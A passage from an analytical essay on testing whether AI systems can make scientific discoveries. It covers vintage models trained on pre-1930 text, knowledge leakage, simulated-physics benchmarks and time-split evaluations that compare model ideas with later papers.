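| **TypewriterLM** | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% | 6% |
| **Talkie** | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 35% |
| **GPT-2 XL** | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% | Not tested |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | Not tested |

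(The recall figures are for versions trained to answer questions, and count only answers with the right year and some further correct information.)

Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-1900 did no better on the harder set. If such a model writes a sentence that resembles relativity, luck, a hint or leakage is a more likely explanation than reasoning.

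Modern wording in the tests accounts for some of TypewriterLM's weakness. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, still 14 percentage points ahead.

### Too little old text

The quality of the text is a bigger problem. Everything in these collections began on paper, so computers transcribed it from scans, and conventional transcription software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues trained models on software and human transcriptions of the same works. With the same amount of compute, the software transcriptions gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of the human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software that uses language models transcribes scans more accurately, but sometimes inserts modern facts.

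The text may also be in the wrong language. Einstein published mainly in German, as did many of the physicists he was responding to, but talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English text. Books from Harvard's library make up nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text, while the papers of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, make up only 0.13%. Some of the books are scientific, but a model trained on this collection would know much less physics than Einstein.

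Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They hoped to release an intermediate model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September their website still listed it as planned. That month, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, still called talkie "currently one of the largest" models of its kind. They also note that talkie is worse than leading modern models at staying coherent in long conversations, which would be a serious handicap in a search like Einstein's.

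A model like the original ChatGPT would probably fail the Einstein test too. Today's best models owe much of their mathematical ability to reinforcement learning, which no one has yet used on this scale with a vintage model. Doing so should be possible, since a checker could score answers to old university examinations in mathematics and physics without exposing the model to anything from after the cutoff.

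### How later knowledge gets in

Training only on old text does not completely prevent leakage. Documents can have the wrong date, and an old book may contain a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The released version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

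Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records that date some journals by when the series began. A volume from the 1960s could pass the filter if the journal first appeared before 1913. This mistake is particularly dangerous for an Einstein test, because scientists publish in long-running journals. *Nature*, for example, began in 1869, so every later volume could pass such a filter, including those that explain relativity.

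To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked the models about events after their cutoffs. Even by a lenient standard, which ignored wrong dates, talkie knew about only 0.9% of them and the leakiest version of TypewriterLM about 0.6%. These figures are less reassuring than they seem, because the models are also bad at recalling what they were supposed to learn. By the same standard, this version of TypewriterLM knew about 20% of the events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events equally often, then information about

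0.6% ÷ 20% = 3%

of the later events got into its training text. The real share could be higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one or two documents, and models remember such facts poorly. A larger model would recall more of its legitimate reading, but also more of the leaks.

Another way to check a cutoff is to measure how surprising a model finds later events. The surprise of a description is

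−log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

so a description of 100 bytes that costs 120 bits has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found similar rises for other vintage models, but not for the modern Llama 3.1.

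This suggests that the cutoffs mostly hold, but an average over thousands of events can't rule out a few leaked pages about relativity. The measure might eventually help test foresight, since a model that predicts later events well should show a smaller rise in surprise after its cutoff. But part of the rise must come from new names and vocabulary, which even an excellent forecaster could not predict.

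Leakage can also occur when developers teach a vintage model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues began with period sources such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the smaller version wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. If a judge can influence a model's formatting, it may also influence which physical explanations the model gives.

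TypewriterLM's developers were stricter. The example answers they trained it on could contain only words from the old passage each answer was based on, plus a short list of common words such as "the". This restriction reduced the quality of its responses surprisingly little. In direct comparisons judged by a modern model, one version of TypewriterLM beat GPT-1900, which had learned from answers written freely by modern models, 46.5% of the time. An Einstein test would probably need rules like these even if they made the system slightly worse at conversation.

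### What a pass or a failure would show

Because of leakage and hints, a system without any talent for discovery might still pass. Bayes's rule shows how much a pass should count. Suppose that a system capable of such a discovery would pass half of the time, and an incapable one would pass 10% of the time through leakage. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is capable by

0.50 ÷ 0.10 = 5

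A failure multiplies them by

0.50 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.56

If someone gave the system a 10% chance of having the ability before such a leaky test, a pass would raise that chance to 36% and a failure would lower it to about 6%. Even after a pass, the system would probably lack the ability.

The result depends heavily on how well the testers prevent accidental passes:

| Chance that an incapable system passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
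|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 0.83 |

Reducing the rate of accidental passes from 10% to 1% makes a pass ten times as informative. Improving the system could not achieve this, because even if a capable system always passed, a pass would multiply the odds that the system is capable by only 10, up from 5.

Failures by today's vintage models say very little about whether machines can make discoveries. Suppose that the question is whether sufficiently large language models could discover relativity. If they could, a model as small as GPT-1900 might still fail 99% of the time. If they could not, it might fail 99.9% of the time. A failure therefore multiplies the odds by

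0.990 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.99

which would move someone who was undecided from 50% to 49.8%.

A small model can still be useful as a control. GPT-1900 is too weak to reason its way to relativity, so if it often passed some version of the test, the prompt would have to contain hints or the judge would have to be too lenient. Testers could run every version on such a model first and use its pass rate to estimate how many passes are accidental. This would miss some leakage, because a larger model memorizes leaked documents better.

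To show that discovery is harder than other skills, a failure at discovery must also be compared with performance on another skill. Levine and colleagues provide such a comparison by testing whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, a language invented decades after the models' training cutoff. They gave the models a few example programs and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models improved slowly as the developers used more compute, but did much worse than models trained on the web. Their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote a function to decode it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

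That is impressive for a model trained on text from before digital computers, but it is far from ordinary programming. If talkie also failed to invent something first invented in 1936, that would not show that discovery is unusually hard for machines, because the model is weak at every difficult task its training text doesn't cover. It would be more informative to find a vintage model that learned to program well from a few examples but still could not make discoveries, or one that made discoveries but could not learn to program well.

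### How much one famous case can show

Even if a model clearly passed the test by deriving general relativity, that might be only weak evidence that it could do research in general. The theory is unusual because no crisis in the data prompted it and much of the later work was mathematical, where AI is already strongest. A system that could derive it might still be unable to discover what causes ulcers, which took laboratory work and years of following patients.

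Passing the test is also weak evidence of other abilities. Coey's imaginary AI would have passed an Einstein test, but it still lags behind the best salespeople, so it would not be generally intelligent in Hassabis's sense.

A single case would refute some strong claims about machines, such as Zahavy's claim that language models can't make this jump. If a model with a secure cutoff of 1906 proposed the equivalence principle and drew the right consequences from it, Zahavy would be wrong, however unusual the example. A pass with a cutoff of 1911 would be weaker evidence, because the model could have read about the principle.

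For broader claims, testers can use more discoveries. If each pass multiplies the odds by 5, three independent passes multiply them by

5 × 5 × 5 = 125

which would raise a 1% chance of being capable to 56%. The three should be as different as possible, such as relativity, natural selection and isotopes, so that a system can't pass them all with one kind of talent. They should also have different training texts and judges. Three passes caused by the same misdated journals would be little better than one.

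More historical tests would still leave out most of the work of choosing problems, because people would have chosen every problem. The May 2026 proposal therefore adds a second test, in which a system that has passed the first receives all current knowledge and tries to make a new breakthrough in a given field. The result would take much longer to judge, and people would still choose the field.

A system might also pass the historical tests and then make no comparable new discovery. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* points out that this might be partly because the remaining theories in physics are too complicated to find or too hard to test. Human physicists have the same difficulty, so a machine's failure to find a new theory as important as relativity would not by itself show that it was worse at discovery than people.

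## Disguised discoveries, simulated worlds and recent knowledge cutoffs

Vintage models are too weak to reveal much about the best AI systems, and the best systems were trained on texts that explain relativity. Testers can still examine a modern model by disguising a known discovery so that the model doesn't recognise it, inventing a world whose laws are in no textbook, or using research that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff.

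### Disguised discoveries

A disguised-discovery test removes the technical terms from a problem. Einstein's problem might become the question of why two apparently unrelated properties of an object always have the same value. A modern model would probably still recognise the problem, just as the model in the experiment with hidden theory names recognised relativity from its formula.

Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *AInstein*, developed a large test of this kind. An early summary by Mishra and colleagues speaks of landmark discoveries, but the full study uses 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference, which are much harder to recall. The test has four steps:

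1. A model reads a paper's abstract and writes a problem statement that leaves out the solution.
2. A solver model sees only this statement and proposes a solution.
3. The solver criticises and revises its draft, and another model then accepts the result or sends it back.
4. A judge model decides whether the proposal is feasible and would solve the problem, and whether it matches the published method.

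The solvers succeeded on more than 70% of the problems but strictly rediscovered the published method less than 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving problems rather than remembering answers. The low rediscovery rate is evidence against recall, but it doesn't show that the other solutions work. Nobody carried them out, and the judge was one of the models being tested.

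Twenty AI researchers then compared models' solutions with human ones for newer papers, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they thought the model's solution more likely to solve the problem 73.5% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that writes directly to a problem statement will seem to answer it well. In the earlier study where people carried out research ideas, reviewers no longer preferred the AI ideas once they saw the results.

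The model that writes the problem in the first step has just read the solution, so it may hint at the answer by mentioning one difficulty and omitting another. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) raises the same concern about hindsight in rediscovery tests generally. Mishra and colleagues told the first model to avoid hints and had a judge check for them. Despite the possibility of remaining hints, the solvers tended to fail when the solution needed an analogy from a different field.

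### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A test in a simulated world can avoid the problem of hints by using a model that has never read anything. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million parameters only on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The planets obeyed Newton's real law of gravity rather than an invented one. The model learned to predict the next position almost perfectly.

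To find out whether it had also learned something like gravity, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further, this time to predict the force on each planet. A model that had already worked out the law should need only a few examples. Its predictions were poor, so they used a program that searches for equations, a descendant of BACON, to find the formula that best described them. Newton's law is

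F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

in which distance plays no part at all. When the researchers gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

The experiment shows that a system can predict very well without finding the underlying law. Kepler's ellipses also predicted the planets' positions without any idea of force. But *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training two neighbouring bins were no more alike than two distant ones. Even after training, a circular orbit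 was a fuzzy cloud in the model's internal map. Without accurate distances, the model could not have found a law that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the model actual coordinates, added noise during training so that it could cope with its own small errors, and limited how far back it could look. With a long view of the past, the model fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With a short one, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. The reason is that over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

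2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model given only the last few positions has too little of the curve to fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the acceleration, which depends on gravity.

None of the three changes gives the model the law itself. But Liu and colleagues knew that Newton's law requires only the recent past, and a system studying something unknown would have to work out how much of the past to use. Their result is therefore another case of people setting up the problem so that a machine can solve it. Both experiments used small models trained only on numbers, so they provide little evidence about what a large language model can do.

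### Worlds with different laws

Testing whether language models can make discoveries requires worlds whose laws they can't recall from their training data. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam et al., 2025) alters 12 real laws of physics, for example by changing an exponent or replacing an addition with a multiplication. This produces 108 new laws, each placed in three settings of increasing complexity, for a total of 324 tasks. The model chooses the values for an experiment, receives the result and tries again. It succeeds if its final formula has the right form, even if the constants are wrong.

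OpenAI's GPT-5 found 72.9% of the laws. Its success rate fell from 92.4% for the easiest laws tested on their own to 29.9% for the hardest laws inside complex systems. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without training in extended reasoning, found only 5.3%. Even slight noise in the measurements sharply reduced accuracy. Running code helped weaker models but made some stronger ones worse, because the stronger models settled too early on a formula that fitted fairly well.

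The easiest laws are only one or two changes away from real ones, so a model can start from a textbook law and try variations. This is a legitimate way to do science, and Asaph Hall did the same when he adjusted the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation to fit Mercury's orbit. But it tests modifying a known framework more than creating a new one.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) made the starting point less familiar by describing three worlds in everyday language. In one, a push gives an object speed instead of acceleration, and the model reads 12 observations, for example that a block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it. The model must infer a set of rules, restate them precisely, predict what happens in new situations, and check its own work for mistakes. Each stage runs in a new session where the model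 sees only its earlier answers. Language models judge the results in two other sessions, and a person settles disagreements if they are frequent.

A trial passes only if the first three stages are all correct. In the first two worlds, the rules must also be concise and well organised.

| World | Main rule | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F = mv** | Force gives speed, not acceleration | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
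| **Aristotle's physics** | Heavier things fall faster, and each substance has a natural place | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| **Decay World** | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Outside knowledge usually makes a discovery test too easy, but here it made the test harder. In four of five trials in the first world, Gemini reintroduced the real law, F = ma, although the observations contradicted it. In Decay World, all 60 of the models' numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, most often because the model assumed that energy was the quantity shrinking by 1%.

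A spring shows the difference. If it starts by swinging 10 cm and the swing itself shrinks by 1% a second, then after 100 seconds it swings

10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm

A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing. If the energy shrank by 1% a second instead, the answer would be

10 × √(0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 6.05 cm

The models had the correct figure for a spring among their observations, but they often used ordinary physics instead when they had to calculate something new.

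Some of the failures were due more to the marking than to reasoning. GPT-5.5 got the rules and predictions right in all five trials of the first world, but failed three of them because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. If repetition and organisation had not been marked, the three models together would have passed 9 of the 15 trials instead of 6. Zhang also banned words such as "density", and a model lost the mark even if it mentioned a banned idea only to reject it.

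Decay World's rule is also hard to apply consistently. If the swing of a fixed-length pendulum narrows by 1% each second, the height it reaches falls by about 2%. But height is also measurable, so the rule should apply to it too. Some of the 23 errors may be reasonable responses to this ambiguity.

The self-reviews are more worrying. In each of the three worlds, the model's reviews reported no errors in at least two thirds of the trials that contained one. An AI system working alone on a long project would need to do much better, since even Einstein took two years to find the flaw in his 1913 theory.

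### Is physics itself the obstacle?

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* proposes using invented worlds to help test whether the remaining theories in physics are out of reach. If AI systems can discover simple theories in those worlds but produce nothing comparable in the real one, the obstacle "may lie not only in AI architecture" but also in physics.

This is a useful idea, but the conclusion follows only if the invented worlds are as difficult as the real one in every other way, and they currently aren't. Someone wrote each law down, so the model can rely on there being one to find. Experiments are free and instant, and the tester lists the quantities that might matter. *NewtonBench* even gives the model the other equations in the system.

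A system could therefore succeed in invented worlds and fail in reality because it is bad at choosing problems, rather than because physics has run out of simple theories. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* itself regards the ability to choose well as the main thing AI lacks. It argues that new ideas are easy to produce, but it is hard to estimate which will be worth the effort.

Better simulated worlds would contain irrelevant quantities, expensive experiments and sometimes no simple law. Testers could also give the same worlds to physicists. If physicists and machines both did well there but made no progress on the same real problems, it would be more plausible that the physics itself makes those problems hard. That argument can't be made yet because machines don't do well enough in simulated worlds. Zhang's models passed no trials in the hardest one.

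### The origins of time-split tests

A time-split test scores a model's ideas or predictions against research published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The method draws heavily on literature-based discovery, which the information scientist Don Swanson began in 1986. Some papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn pale and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood, but the two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson noticed the link and suggested that fish oil might help these patients. A small clinical trial in 1989 found that it benefited some of them.

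Researchers who later built programs to find such links often tested them on Swanson's case, using only papers from before 1986. This kept the answer out of the program's input, but the developers knew it and could keep adjusting the program until it ranked fish oil first.

In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues used a broader test in materials science. They trained word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A material whose numbers were close to those of "thermoelectric" was a candidate for turning heat into electricity, even if no paper had ever suggested it. Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, count this among the great successes of such methods. Tshitoyan and colleagues trained versions on papers up to various past years and checked which materials researchers went on to study. Within five years, a top-50 candidate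 was about eight times as likely as a random material to be studied as a thermoelectric. The test did not measure whether the materials worked.

Even a careful time split can let later knowledge leak into a model. Gebhart and Funk note that a model's tokenizer, the list of word pieces it uses to read text, may contain terms that became common only later. Citation links between papers can also reveal which old ideas turned out to be related. To avoid this, they trained a separate model for every year from 2013 to 2025, each with its own tokenizer and citation data. These models often matched or beat models of similar size built with fewer precautions. But they only represent documents as numbers and can't propose ideas, so tests of idea generation have to rely on the cutoffs of ordinary language models.

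### Matching ideas to later papers

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, had a language model, Llama 3.3, propose 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For half of them it could search papers from before June 2023, starting each time from one particular paper. For the other half it received only the name of the topic. Jiang then compared every idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. An idea matches a paper if a program rates the two texts as at least 0.96 similar, where 1 means identical. Each paper has an impact score

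h = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × v

where c is its citation count, scaled so that the most cited paper gets 1 and the least cited gets 0, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the highest h among the papers it matches, or zero if it matches none.

Ideas from the system with search scored 0.297 on average, and ideas from the system without it scored 0.119. A judge model rated the two sets almost equally for overall quality, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas from the system with search, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on later impact, with a correlation of −0.29.

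The formula measures impact less well than it seems to. The median idea from the system with search scored 0.403, the score for matching a leading conference paper with almost no citations on this scale. Taking the highest score also favours ideas that resemble many papers. If one paper in five appeared at a leading conference, an idea with nine matches would have an 87% chance of matching at least one such paper, compared with 49% for an idea with three matches. The ideas from the system with search averaged 9.0 matches, and the others averaged 3.3.

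Jiang's time split also has a mistake. Llama 3.3's knowledge runs to December 2023, six months into the period the test treats as the future. The model may therefore have seen work from those six months, which Jiang wrongly describes as a safety margin. One of the ideas Jiang highlights as a success matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method released in August 2023. The leak affects both systems, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it does make the model look better at anticipating research than it was.

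### Forecasting citations and awards

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks models to judge other people's work instead of proposing their own. The models receive a fixed collection of older evidence and have no internet access. They predict which papers will be cited most, which will win awards, what particular professors will work on next, and how well AI models will score on benchmarks. The test has more than 30,000 questions, and a program can mark all of them.

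Letting models explore the evidence with software tools raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points on citations but changed it little on awards. The award questions cover papers from before and after the cutoff. If models relied on memory, they should do worse on the later papers, but seven of the 11 did better. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 1.5% on the earlier papers and 23.1% on the later ones.

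However, that is weak evidence of foresight, because the best model reached only 33.6% on the later papers, and random guessing among the four award levels would be right 25% of the time. Scores close to zero suggest a problem other than poor memory or judgement, such as a strong bias towards one answer.

### Lost memory or harder problems?

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a longer task. It turned 30 neuroscience papers into trees of questions, studies and results. A model reads the main topic, proposes a question and designs a study. If its proposal is close enough to something in the paper, it sees the real result; otherwise it gets a hint. Its score depends on how much of the tree it explores and how many of the paper's conclusions it reaches with proper evidence. The best model explored only about 35% of the questions.

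Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers from after its cutoff, four of the five in all. Cui takes this as a sign that much of the models' apparent skill comes from memory, but leaves open whether the drop reflects a deeper limit on their reasoning.

There are at least three possible causes. The models may have remembered the older papers, the newer papers may be harder, or the models may lack recent background knowledge that any neuroscientist would have. Only the first would mean the earlier scores were inflated. The third is a handicap, but developers could largely remove it by letting the models search the literature.

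Comparing two of the models shows how unclear the evidence is. Cui lists cutoffs of June 2024 for OpenAI's o3 and July 2024 for DeepSeek-R1, so nearly the same papers count as new for both. If models do worse on new papers because they can't have memorized them, or because those papers are harder, both scores should have dropped, but only o3's did. There were 30 papers in total, so chance could easily explain the difference.

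A better test would compare models with different cutoffs on the same papers. Papers from autumn 2024 came after o3's cutoff but before Gemini 2.5 Pro's, in January 2025. If memory is the cause, Gemini should have an advantage on those papers and lose it on papers from later in 2025. If newer papers are just harder, both models' scores should fall together.

Such comparisons need accurate cutoffs, which are hard to establish. Cui puts the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data at September 2025, while Ye and colleagues use a cutoff of January 2025 for the same model. If Cui is right, some of the "future" papers in *Proof of Time* came out before the model's training data ended.

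### Being right or being fashionable

All of these time-split tests partly reward a model for predicting what researchers will do. Jiang calls this "conformity bias" and accepts it as a reasonable tradeoff for an objective measure. The bias is a serious problem for the kind of discovery that matters most. If a model had proposed in June 1979 that bacteria cause ulcers, it would have scored zero on a test with Jiang's 30-month window, because Warren and Marshall did not publish their findings until 1983. A proposal for a slightly better acid-reducing drug would probably have matched several papers.

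A longer window would help with ideas that are merely early, but not with good ideas that nobody ever tries, and it would still reward popular ideas that turn out to be wrong. *InquiTree* has a related weakness, because a model that finds a better route than the paper's gets a hint to go back. The warning from *IdeaTaste* also applies, since the model whose proposals most often matched later papers received the worst expert reviews.

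Testers can avoid much of this problem by asking models to predict experimental results instead of what researchers will publish. In BrainBench (2025), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed language models and neuroscientists a recent abstract alongside a copy with altered results, and asked which was real. The models were right 81% of the time on average and the experts 63%. Knowing which topics are fashionable helps little on this test, because both versions describe the same study. But someone had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and narrowed the outcome to two possibilities, so the models' success shows that they can judge which results are likely, but not which experiments are worth doing.
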